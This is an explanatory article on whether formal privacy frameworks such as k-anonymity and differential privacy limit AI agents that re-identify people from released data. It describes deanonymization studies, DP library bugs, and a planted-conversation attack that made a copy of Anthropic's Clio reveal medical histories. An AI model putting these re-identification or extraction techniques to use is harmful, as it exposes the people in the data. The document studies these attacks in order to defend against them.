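# Do formal privacy guarantees survive inference by capable AI agents?

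## What the four privacy frameworks promise

A formal privacy guarantee is a precise, usually mathematical, statement of how well a data release protects the people it describes. Hospitals, statistics offices and technology companies rely on these guarantees when they publish tables, transcripts or summaries based on personal records. The best-known frameworks are k-anonymity, for which Latanya Sweeney published the standard account in 2002; contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004; and differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. A fourth approach, synthetic data, replaces real records with artificial ones.

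All four frameworks predate agents, which are language models that can search the web, use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose a company publishes interview transcripts without names, and someone gives one to an agent and asks who the speaker is. Anthropic, an AI developer, published 1,250 interviews of roughly this kind in December 2025. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a widely available agent on twenty-four of the interviews with scientists and linked six of them to specific scientific works. The question is whether any of the four frameworks still limits what such an attacker can find out, and how tightly.

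### What an attacker can try

Attackers may want different things from the same data. Re-identification means linking an unnamed record or text to a specific person. Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person that the data does not state, such as a speaker's income from how they describe their commute. Membership inference means working out whether a person's data was in a dataset, which can be harmful if the dataset is, for example, the patient list of an addiction clinic. An attacker can succeed at one and fail at the others.

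Precision and recall measure how well re-identification works. Precision is the share of the attacker's claimed identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of all the people in the dataset whom the attacker correctly identifies. An agent that names somebody for 20 transcripts out of 100, and gets 18 of them right, has a precision of 90% and a recall of 18%. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026), a test suite for such attacks, computes precision only over the names that the agent marks as high-confidence. An attack with low recall still exposes the people it correctly identifies. Low precision also does harm, because each wrong guess attributes one person's words to another.

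### k-anonymity

The eight patients below are invented. A hospital holds their exact details and wants to give researchers a version without names.

| Patient | Postcode | Age | Sex | Released postcode | Released age | Released sex | Diagnosis (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4011 | 31 | F | 401* | 30–39 | * | Asthma |
| 2 | 4011 | 34 | M | 401* | 30–39 | * | Influenza |
| 3 | 4012 | 36 | F | 401* | 30–39 | * | Diabetes |
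| 4 | 4012 | 38 | F | 401* | 30–39 | * | Asthma |
| 5 | 4021 | 51 | M | 402* | 50–59 | * | Cancer |
| 6 | 4021 | 54 | F | 402* | 50–59 | * | Cancer |
| 7 | 4022 | 55 | M | 402* | 50–59 | * | Cancer |
| 8 | 4022 | 58 | M | 402* | 50–59 | * | Cancer |

Deleting the names alone would not protect these patients, because each has a combination of postcode, age and sex that no other patient shares. A neighbour who knows that a 54-year-old woman from 4021 went to this hospital can pick out patient 6. Details like these, which don't include a name but together help to single a person out, are called quasi-identifiers. Someone with a second list that pairs names with the same details could identify every patient in the table.

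*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts, William Weld, in hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their families. The state's Group Insurance Commission believed the data were anonymous, and had given them to researchers and sold them to industry. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars. Six people on it had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney had estimated from 1990 census figures that birth date, sex and ZIP code were likely to single out 87% of Americans.

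*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) examines a weak point in the story. The voter list held 54,805 names in a city of roughly 99,000 people, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 fifty-year-old men in that ZIP code. If the number was the same at the time of the match, the chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. News reports made the match safe. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, local television had shown the footage repeatedly, and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis. Barth-Jones also cites a later calculation by Philippe Golle, which put the share of Americans whom the three details could single out at 63%. Both corrections seem sound, but they make the attack depend less on the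 voter list and more on scattered public reports, which a web-searching agent is good at gathering.

Sweeney proposed coarsening the quasi-identifiers until every record shares its combination of values with at least k−1 others. Generalisation replaces a value with a broader one, such as 31 with 30–39, and suppression blanks a value out, as in the sex column above. The released columns satisfy k-anonymity with k = 4, and the neighbour looking for the woman from 4021 now finds four candidate records.

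If a woman's record is one of four in a k-anonymous group and all four people have cancer, her neighbour can learn that she has cancer without knowing which record is hers. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, calls this the homogeneity attack and estimates how often it would be possible. In a table of 60,000 people with three equally likely diagnoses, 5-anonymity gives about 12,000 groups of five. The chance that all five people in a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81, so about 148 groups are uniform and 740 people are exposed. A larger k makes uniform groups rarer but doesn't rule them out. As *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) points out, k-anonymity doesn't constrain the sensitive values inside a group, so forty patients on a cancer ward can be 40-anonymous even though they all have cancer.

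The patients in 401* are better protected, unless the attacker knows something extra. A colleague who is sure that patient 2 has neither asthma nor diabetes can conclude that he had influenza. Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain a good spread of sensitive values. By a simple count of distinct diagnoses, the 401* group has three and the 402* group has one, so the table as a whole is only 1-diverse. *A-COMPASS* (2026), a recent formal treatment of anonymity, still introduces the problem with a similar 2-anonymous table.

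Repeated releases cause a separate problem. Suppose the hospital later publishes a second table that keeps sex and diagnosis but suppresses postcode and age. It contains four women and four men, so it is also 4-anonymous. Influenza occurs once in each table, so anyone who matches the two on that diagnosis learns that the influenza patient is a man in his thirties from 401*. Everyone else in his group is a woman with asthma or diabetes, so the two releases together single him out even though each is 4-anonymous. Sweeney recognized this problem and recommended that data holders either treat everything already released as a quasi-identifier or build each later release on the first one.

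Sweeney also acknowledged that the scheme assumes the data holder can tell which attributes might appear in outside sources. The aim was protection against "known attacks", and in an earlier paper Sweeney had called anonymity "in the eye of the beholder", since the risk depends on what the recipient already has. The assumption is reasonable for three demographic columns, but when somebody in a transcript mentions an unusual fellowship and a flood in their home town, it is hard to say which details would *not* count as quasi-identifiers.

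### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a release, where k-anonymity is a property of the table that comes out. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, define it by comparing neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets that differ in one person's data. In its most widely used form, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

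Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition applies in both directions, so including a person's data cannot make any output much more or less likely. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Leaving δ aside, one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, which is too loose to be a meaningful limit.

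Say the hospital wants to publish how many of its eight patients have cancer. The true count is 4, and without patient 6 it would be 3. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital can meet the definition, with δ = 0, by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. At ε = 1, the published number is above 3.5 about 70% of the time if patient 6 is in the data and about 30% of the time if she is not. The ratio is 2.3, below the cap of 2.7. A neighbour who sees "4.2" gets only a hint about her diagnosis, even if the neighbour already knows the other seven.

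Adding noise reduces accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 makes a count of four unreliable but has no practical effect on a count of four thousand. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised guidelines for judging claims of differential privacy in March 2025. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, warns that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise.

δ is an allowance for failure, and it deserves suspicion. The blog Ted is writing things gives the example of an algorithm that nearly always returns the number 42 and, with probability δ, returns the entire database. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Dwork and colleagues add that the relaxed definition keeps roughly its original meaning when δ is much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. A procedure that published each record in full with a probability of one in a thousand would meet the definition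 at δ = 0.001, and on a dataset of 10,000 people it would expose about ten of them every time it ran.

The differential privacy guarantee depends on what "differ in one person's data" means. Some definitions treat two datasets as neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other, while others require replacing one record with a different one. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* notes that under the replacement definition, neighbours always have the same number of records, so a data holder can publish the exact total at any ε.

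The unit of privacy, which is whatever counts as one contribution under the guarantee, matters more. In the table above it was one patient with one row, but real patients come back and can add more rows. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a documentation page from an open-source software project, compares two units using taxi trips. A person-level guarantee stops an attacker from learning whether somebody took any taxis, whereas a trip-level guarantee hides each trip but may reveal roughly how many the person took. If nobody takes more than ten trips, the trip-level version needs a tenth of the noise at the same ε, which explains its appeal. But for someone who takes ten trips, ε = 1 per trip amounts to a person-level guarantee of only ε = 10. For text, the unit can be a word, a conversation or everything a person supplied, so an ε means very little without its unit.

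Budgets also add up across releases, a property called composition. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish statistics at ε = 1, a patient in both still has a guarantee at ε = 2. The protection weakens by a known amount, whereas combining the two 4-anonymous tables removed patient 2's protection entirely.

### Contextual integrity and synthetic data

Contextual integrity comes from philosophy and law and contains no ε or k. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tried to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where nothing is secret in the ordinary sense. The theory holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and that privacy survives when the information flows according to those norms. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives a medical example in which it is appropriate for a patient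 to tell a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. Patient 6's diagnosis can pass from the ward to a specialist without a breach, but it is a breach if the diagnosis reaches her employer, whether through a named file or a guess from the 4-anonymous table.

Synthetic data consists of artificial records made to resemble a real dataset. The hospital could fit a statistical model to its eight patients, draw eight new ones from it, and publish those. No row would belong to a real patient, but a model that fit the table well would still produce people in their fifties from 402* with cancer. The protection depends on what data the generator uses. If it uses only differentially private statistics, the synthetic records inherit that guarantee (see the glossary). If it uses the raw data, the records have no particular guarantee just because they are synthetic. The 822 interviews in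 Wen and Li's test suite are an extreme case. A language model wrote each one around public facts about a real person, and the best agents still named the right person for 47–48% of them.

### Which of them limits an attacker

Differential privacy is the only one of the four frameworks that bounds what an attacker can learn, and the bound covers only what the attacker learns because a particular person's data was included. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* shows that no database can meet the older ideal of revealing nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Differential privacy instead bounds the added risk of taking part, and this bound holds whatever the attacker already knows or later does with the output.

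k-anonymity describes the released table. Anyone can check it by counting rows, and the count comes out the same whether the attacker owns a voter list or can search the whole web, which is why Dwork and colleagues call it a "syntactic" property. Contextual integrity is a norm about information flows. It can condemn a disclosure, or excuse one, but it does nothing to make a disclosure harder. Synthetic data is a way of making a release, and any bound on the attacker has to come from the generator.

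People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to rely on when the attacker is an AI agent. Some hold that differential privacy withstands any attacker, present or future, and that the other frameworks fail because their protection depends on guessing what the attacker knows. Critics answer that formal guarantees hide one person's contribution to a dataset, while the harm comes from what a capable system infers and where the information ends up. A third view, closer to data protection law, is that anonymity need only withstand a realistic attacker, so the question is what a competent person could do with current tools.

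## The view that differential privacy holds against any attacker

k-anonymity asks a data holder to guess what an attacker already knows. Cynthia Dwork, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, three of the four people who introduced differential privacy, wanted a definition that needs no such guess. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, phrase the result as a promise from a data holder to a person: allowing us to use your data will not affect you, "no matter what other studies, data sets, or information sources, are available". On this view a language model with a search engine is one more information source, and the promise already covers it.

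Dwork and Roth give the example of Netflix, which published viewing histories without names for a competition to improve its recommendations. Three film titles and rough viewing dates can be enough to single someone out, and attackers identified subscribers by linking the histories to the Internet Movie Database. Dwork and Roth argue that if Netflix had used a differentially private procedure, the film database would have helped an attacker no more against a subscriber whose history was in the data than against one whose history was left out.

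In *Research highlight*, Damien Desfontaines argues that "privacy-preserving" systems should meet the standard cryptographers apply to a new protocol, which they ignore unless it specifies the attacker it defends against and includes a security analysis. Desfontaines was responding to a laboratory attack on a copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising what its users talk about, in which planted conversations caused the copy to reveal medical histories. Clio's safeguards carry no formal guarantee. Desfontaines asks only that people who don't use differential privacy explain why. Weinbaum and Kamp, writing as privacy lawyers in *The case for differential privacy in the age of agentic AI*, also argue for differential privacy, calling it one of the strongest answers available to systems that keep inferring and acting by themselves.

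### No computation on the output weakens the bound

The claim that agents change nothing rests on a short proof about post-processing, which means anything that happens to an output after release without further access to the original data. Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure, and let f stand for whatever the attacker does with its output. f could be a spreadsheet formula, or an agent that reads the release, runs a thousand web searches and writes down a name. Take any set S of conclusions that f might reach, and let T be the set of outputs that lead f to a conclusion in S. Then f ends up in S exactly when M's output falls in T, so for neighbouring datasets D and D′

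Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality in the middle is the definition of differential privacy applied to T, and the two equalities restate the definition of T. If f makes random choices, as a language model does when it samples words, the argument holds for each fixed outcome of those choices and therefore on average over them. The argument assumes nothing about how f works, so it holds however capable f is and however long it runs.

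The web pages that the agent reads count as part of f, because they are the same whichever of the two datasets the hospital holds. The theorem does not cover an agent that breaks into the hospital's server, or a second release computed from the same records, which uses up more of the privacy budget.

A better attacker can still do more damage, because most attacks extract less information than the bound allows. A capable agent can extract up to that limit but not beyond it.

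### What the bound does to an attacker's beliefs

Return to the neighbour who wonders whether patient 6 has cancer and already knows the diagnoses of the other seven patients. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The neighbour's odds after seeing an output t are the prior odds multiplied by

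Pr[M(D) = t] / Pr[M(D′) = t],

where D is the table in which patient 6 has cancer and D′ is the table in which she doesn't. The two tables differ by the replacement of one record. Under the replace-one version of ε-differential privacy the ratio is therefore at most e^ε, which gives

posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds.

The same reasoning with the tables swapped shows that the odds cannot fall by more than a factor of e^ε either. The hospital's noisy cancer count at ε = 1 reaches both limits. Any published figure of 4 or more multiplies the neighbour's odds by exactly e, about 2.7, and any figure of 3 or less divides them by e.

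A belief of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 3, the release can multiply those odds by up to about 20, giving 20 to 99, which is a belief of 17%. The table gives the highest belief a release allows from two starting beliefs.

| ε | Largest multiplier on the odds | Starting from 1% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 97% |
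| 10 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 99.997% |

The last column is the one relevant to agents. Suppose an agent's belief starts at 1% and rises to 60% after it finds a fundraising page, a sister's posts about hospital visits and a change in patient 6's working hours. If the hospital then publishes its count at ε = 1, the agent's belief can rise to 80% at most. The guarantee limits only the move from 60% to 80%, not the earlier rise from 1% to 60%, which would have happened even if patient 6 had never been in the hospital's data. Defenders of differential privacy think this is the right scope, since a hospital can only be responsible for what it releases.

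Under the add-or-remove version of the definition, changing one diagnosis to another takes two steps, removing a record and adding a different one, so the multiplier on the attacker's odds becomes e^2ε instead of e^ε. At ε = 1, that lets a belief of 1% rise to 6.9% instead of 2.7%. When people quote an ε without saying which version they mean, readers can't tell which multiplier applies.

The odds rule also needs the attacker either to know the other records or to hold beliefs about them that are independent of the target's. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, explain why with a study of smoking and lung disease. An insurer that knew of no link between them reads the study and raises the premiums of every smoker, including Alice, whether or not Alice took part. Its belief about her has moved a long way, and no useful study could prevent that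 for every possible starting belief. (People disagree about whether such an inference breaches Alice's privacy at all.)

Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare two posteriors: what the insurer believes after the real study, and what it would have believed had the researchers replaced Alice's record with a blank. Whatever the insurer believed beforehand, ε-differential privacy keeps the two within a factor of e^2ε. One e^ε comes from the likelihood of the output and the other from the total that Bayes' rule divides by. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.22. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this kind of comparison to newer variants of the definition, with applications to the 2020 US census. Its only assumption about the attacker's prior is that the attacker can't see the random numbers behind the noise.

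The result is weaker when δ is not zero. Kasiviswanathan and Smith need δ to be smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people and ε = 0.1, that threshold is one in a million, and with δ just below it their theorem still allows the comparison to fail with a probability of nearly 40%. Reducing that probability to 0.4% requires a δ of one in ten billion.

### Attackers who know or planted the other records

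Differential privacy requires its inequality to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those in which the attacker wrote all the records but one. This is why planting records doesn't help the attacker.

Adding fake records does help an attacker against k-anonymity. If the neighbour registers three invented women in their fifties from postcode area 402* as patients, a hospital aiming for k = 4 may group them with patient 6. The neighbour can then ignore the three rows she made up and read patient 6's diagnosis in the fourth. The same trick doesn't help against the noisy count, because the invented patients change the true total by a number she knows and can subtract. The noise still obscures patient 6's contribution as much as before.

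In earlier work, Dwork and colleagues had proved protection only against an "informed" attacker, who knows every row except one. They presented the 2006 definition as directly covering attackers with any amount of prior knowledge.

An attacker can also isolate one person's data by asking questions instead of planting records. Dwork and Roth give the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people *not named X* have it. Each question covers a large group, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals X's status. A data holder could refuse suspicious pairs, but a refusal can itself reveal information, and if the query language is rich enough there may be no procedure that can recognise every such pair. Adding noise to both answers avoids the problem. If each answer is ε-differentially private, the pair is 2ε-differentially private,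 however the attacker words the questions. Dwork and colleagues proved that privacy losses can also be added up this way when the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as an agent with access to a query interface would.

### Releases add up

If two releases use independent noise, the probability of seeing a particular pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one person's data changes those probabilities by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 each therefore have a combined bound of ε = 10.

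Allowing a small δ′ gives a tighter total, because the noise seldom falls in the attacker's favour every time. For k releases at ε each, the standard "advanced" bound is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 each and δ′ of one in a million, this bound is about 6.3, which is an improvement but still a weak guarantee.

Data holders often don't know about each other's releases, so they can't follow Sweeney's advice to take earlier tables into account. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, tested what an attacker gains by comparing tables that separate organisations have published about the same people. In tests on two census databases, k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and a third variant, t-closeness, were all vulnerable to this attack. Some schemes make it harder to work out which group a person is in,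 for instance by publishing group averages, but picking the group with the nearest average was still right for about 70% of people.

Differentially private releases keep their guarantees without coordination. Two hospitals can design their releases without knowing about each other, and the total privacy loss is still at most the sum of their privacy budgets. If one hospital uses a method that isn't differentially private, the other's guarantee still holds, because the first hospital's table becomes part of what the attacker knows. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls this property, composition, the most important one differential privacy has, and starts from the fact that many entities will have access to our data.

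The sum of the privacy losses is useful only if someone knows it, and usually nobody does. A person who appears in twenty datasets, each published at ε = 1 by a different company, has a combined guarantee of ε = 20, which barely limits what an attacker can learn, even though each company kept to a strict budget. Human attackers rarely bothered to collect twenty releases about one person, but this is routine work for an agent, so the total matters more now than it did when the theory was new.

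The guarantee for a group follows from changing its members' data one person at a time. Each change multiplies the bound by e^ε, so a procedure that protects one person at ε = 1 protects a family of four, taken together, at ε = 4. If the family shares an inherited condition and the attacker initially thinks this has a 1% probability, the release could raise that to 36%. δ also grows, to about 31 times its original value.

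### Large budgets

The table above has little comfort for anyone who relies on ε = 10. The same is true of membership inference. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, state the limit in terms of errors:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

An attacker who wants to know who attended an addiction clinic might accept wrongly naming 1% of the people who didn't. Leaving δ aside, this attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the patients at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 10 the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attacker.

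Defenders reply that the bound describes the worst case and that real attacks on systems with large budgets tend to achieve far less than it allows. Desfontaines points to Urania, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, which resisted the planted-conversation attack much better than Clio even at ε = 25. This evidence is useful, since large budgets are common where the data is text, but it covers only particular attacks, and differential privacy was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. The mathematics protects people at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 25 their privacy depends mostly on attackers being less efficient than the theory permits, which better agents could change.

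### When the software is wrong

The argument so far depends on the code adding the noise it should. Cebere and colleagues audited twelve widely used open-source differential privacy libraries and found thirteen violations. In *Research post*, an account of the audit, two of the auditors, Erb and Fitzsimons, use the phrase "your ε was a lie" to describe how a developer feels on discovering such a violation.

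The mistakes are usually in the code around the noise-adding functions, which has to calculate how much noise to add. That amount depends on the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the figure before noise is added. The auditors' tool runs a program on one dataset and records each call to a noise-adding function, along with the noisy result. It then runs the program again on a neighbouring dataset and returns the recorded results instead of generating new ones. If the program is correct, everything outside those calls is identical in both runs, and the figures passed into the calls differ by no more than the declared sensitivity. In one of their examples, a program declares a sensitivity of 1 but doubles a count before adding noise, so three records give 6 and four give 8, a difference of 2.

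| Library | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Removes outliers, then computes on the original data anyway | One outlier can move the result by any amount |
| Synthcity | In one configuration the noise formula gives zero | Publishes the true value |
| Diffprivlib | Uses a variable's lower limit twice and never its upper limit | Too little noise, possibly none |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two private routines and charges for one | Real cost of 2ε where it reports ε |
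| Opacus | Sets a parameter from the exact size of the dataset | Leaks the size, which add-or-remove treats as private |

A small mistake like the MOSTLY AI error can weaken the bound. Whenever both routines run, a reported ε of 1 is really 2, so an attacker's 1% belief can rise to as much as 6.9% instead of 2.7%. The Opacus flaw matters mainly for small datasets, but it was still there at the time of the audit, more than two years after someone had reported a similar issue.

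Almost every library also mishandled infinite values and NaN, the marker for an undefined number. Comparisons with NaN return false, so it passes the check meant to clip extreme values. Only Google's library handled these inputs correctly throughout. The main tool found no violations in OpenDP's Python bindings, Google's clustering algorithm, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy or PipelineDP. However, a clean result covers only the datasets the auditors tried, and they stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the count of thirteen is a minimum.

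Computer arithmetic causes a subtler failure. The proof for Laplace noise assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store about sixteen. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the usual way of generating the noise can produce only some of the possible values, and that the set of reachable values depends on the true answer. The last few digits of a published figure may be reachable from a true count of 4 and impossible from a count of 3. An attacker who sees them then knows for certain which of the two counts is true, whatever the ε. All four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable. Rounding the noisy output to a coarse grid by the method Mironov proposed repairs the flaw and slightly reduces accuracy.

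Response time can also leak information. If a program takes longer to generate large noise than small noise, an attacker who times the reply can estimate the noise and subtract it. The post-processing theorem does not prevent this, because the response time is a second output that the proof did not cover.

An agent that can find a bug of this sort doesn't need to find a flaw in the mathematics. Cebere and colleagues found theirs in a few days with a conventional testing tool and no inside knowledge of the code. Language models have already found real vulnerabilities in related software. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic code, found some by running models on open-source cryptography projects, in some runs with only a simple prompt. It would be surprising if bugs in differential privacy libraries were harder to find.

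Models can also check privacy guarantees for data holders. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked language models whether 713 algorithms, as described, met their stated privacy guarantees. In the 588 textbook cases, the incorrect versions had too little noise, for example half the required amount. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well on these at their strongest reasoning settings. The other 125 cases came from the research literature, and no model was consistently reliable on them, not even the newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving the models relevant references noticeably improved their accuracy. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what a data holder could do now.

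Code that models write needs checking too. *DPCheatSheet* (2025) tested a teaching aid for people who use language models to write differentially private programs. Participants looked for mistakes in two programs written by a model, one computing an average and the other z-scores. Those who had used the aid found 66.7% of the mistakes, against about 15% in the comparison group.

The US government's advice reflects these failures. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), NIST Special Publication 800-226, began as a draft in December 2023, partly in response to a presidential order on AI that October. NIST had in mind buyers who hear from a software vendor that re-identification is impossible and cannot judge the claim. Near and colleagues arrange the things to check as a pyramid, with ε at the top, the factors that can undermine it below,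 and how the organisation collects the data at the base. Each layer depends on the ones underneath, so a small ε gives little protection if the code is faulty or the database is insecure. The guidelines also list "privacy hazards", common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system.

### Guarantees that depend on encryption

Dwork and Roth note that nearly all the algorithms in their book hold against attackers with unlimited computing power. Systems that run under encryption are an important exception. Suppose a hundred hospitals want to publish a joint cancer count but don't trust anyone with their individual figures. They can encrypt the figures and compute the total together, adding noise along the way, so that only the noisy total is ever readable.

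An eavesdropper also sees the encrypted messages. Each decrypts to one exact figure, so the standard definition fails against an attacker with enough computing power to recover it. Cryptographers therefore use a weaker version, computational differential privacy, in which the inequality has to hold only for attackers limited to a feasible amount of computation. The post-processing theorem then covers only what those attackers could do to the output.

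What counts as feasible is changing. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said this was no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. Their statement doesn't name the vulnerable schemes, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any system for private statistics uses them. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the US National Security Agency has said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Someone could collect the messages that the hospitals exchange today and read them in ten years.

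The noisy total would be as safe then as it is now, because its protection comes from the noise alone. Hospitals that want the same assurance for their individual figures can each add enough noise to protect their own patients before sending those figures. With a hundred hospitals, this would make the error in the joint count about ten times as large as adding noise once, to the total.

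## The view that formal guarantees protect the wrong thing

Suppose the hundred hospitals get the noise, the code and the encryption right, and then sell their joint cancer statistics to a life insurer. Many patients would feel betrayed, even if ε was small enough. Critics of formal guarantees think the patients' complaint is about privacy, and that a definition that excludes it misses what people care about. Most of these critics draw on contextual integrity, which judges whether information went where it should have.

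### The five parameters

The 2004 version of the theory had two kinds of norm. As *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* explains, norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution cover where the information may go next. Later versions use a single template. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, information type, and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Examples of transmission principles are "in confidence", "with a warrant" and "with the subject's consent".

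Say that patient 6 drives a bus and tells her doctor about dizzy spells.

| | She tells her doctor | The doctor tells a specialist | The doctor tells the bus company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Patient | Doctor | Doctor |
| Recipient | Doctor | Specialist | Employer |
| Subject | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Type of information | Symptom | Symptom | Symptom |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | On a referral she asked for | Without her knowledge |
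| Fits the norms of medicine? | Yes | Yes | No |

The symptom is the same in every column, so a rule that only sorted information into "sensitive" and "not sensitive" would treat them all alike. In the last column, if she had asked the doctor to write to the company to support a sick pay claim, only the transmission principle would be different, and the letter would be fine.

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms but then weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medicine's purpose of making people healthier supports confidentiality, because patients who fear that their employer will hear about their symptoms may lie to doctors or stay away. Sometimes the same purpose counts against confidentiality, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials. The dizzy bus driver is a hard case of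 this kind. Her passengers' safety might justify a legal duty to inform the licensing authority, but it is a weaker reason for telling her employer.

The theory treats public information in the same way, which matters when the attacker is an agent reading the open web. Nissenbaum argues that ten people glimpsing your shopping cart on ten occasions is different from one party recording all ten. In a 2025 lecture, she reported that when she and Kirsten Martin asked people to rate flows of information, respondents cared where data came from even when it was in public records.

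### When the two standards disagree

A release can satisfy differential privacy and still break a norm. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions the Crisis Text Line, a helpline that admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. If the helpline had trained the model itself, at ε = 0.1 for each person, and handed over only the model, the bound would have held for everyone who had ever texted. But the helpline would still have used messages from people seeking help in a crisis to build a customer service product.

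People also share data every day in ways that respect privacy without a formal guarantee. When a doctor refers patient 6, the specialist receives her full record with her name on it. That transfer does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, yet it respects her privacy, and adding noise to the record could endanger her.

Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, call differential privacy descriptive and contextual integrity normative, and think each lacks what the other has. The definition of differential privacy does not specify which ε a data holder should choose. Early theoretical work suggested 0.1 or 0.01, practitioners now prefer 1 to 8, and Apple faced a backlash when people suspected it of using 42. Benthall and Cummings propose adding a sixth item to the template, the technical treatment the information receives on the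 way. A norm could then require, for example, that patients' answers reach researchers only after each patient's device has randomised them at ε = 1/2. They admit that few people understand differential privacy well enough to have expectations about it, so there is often no norm yet.

### Secrets that several people know

Brown and colleagues also object to the unit of privacy, and this objection applies even if the recipient is entirely proper. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. A company then trains a language model on everyone's messages.

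If the unit is one message, the guarantee hides any single message, but the others can still reveal the divorce. If the unit is everything Alice wrote, the guarantee doesn't cover Bob's two messages. The company could expand the unit to all of Alice's conversations, including the replies, but that would still leave out Bob's message to Charlie. Brown and colleagues say the ideal would be a guarantee for each secret. Someone would then have to define where each secret begins and ends, a judgement that differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

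Group guarantees help only with small groups. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year before publication. At ε = 0.1 per person, the bound for a secret that 300 people wrote about is e³⁰, or roughly ten trillion, which is no protection. The material was no less confidential because 300 people knew about it.

Some secrets also belong to people who supplied no data. Brown and colleagues found that an employee of the energy company Enron had emailed his wife's social security number to a coworker. A guarantee covering everything he wrote would also protect her number, but only if it appeared in nobody else's emails.

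Brown and colleagues acknowledge that none of this contradicts the mathematics. They also accept that training with differential privacy is better than training without it, and that it suits data such as search histories, where a person's secrets mostly stay in their own records. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use, and perhaps let each user adapt the model privately with their own data.

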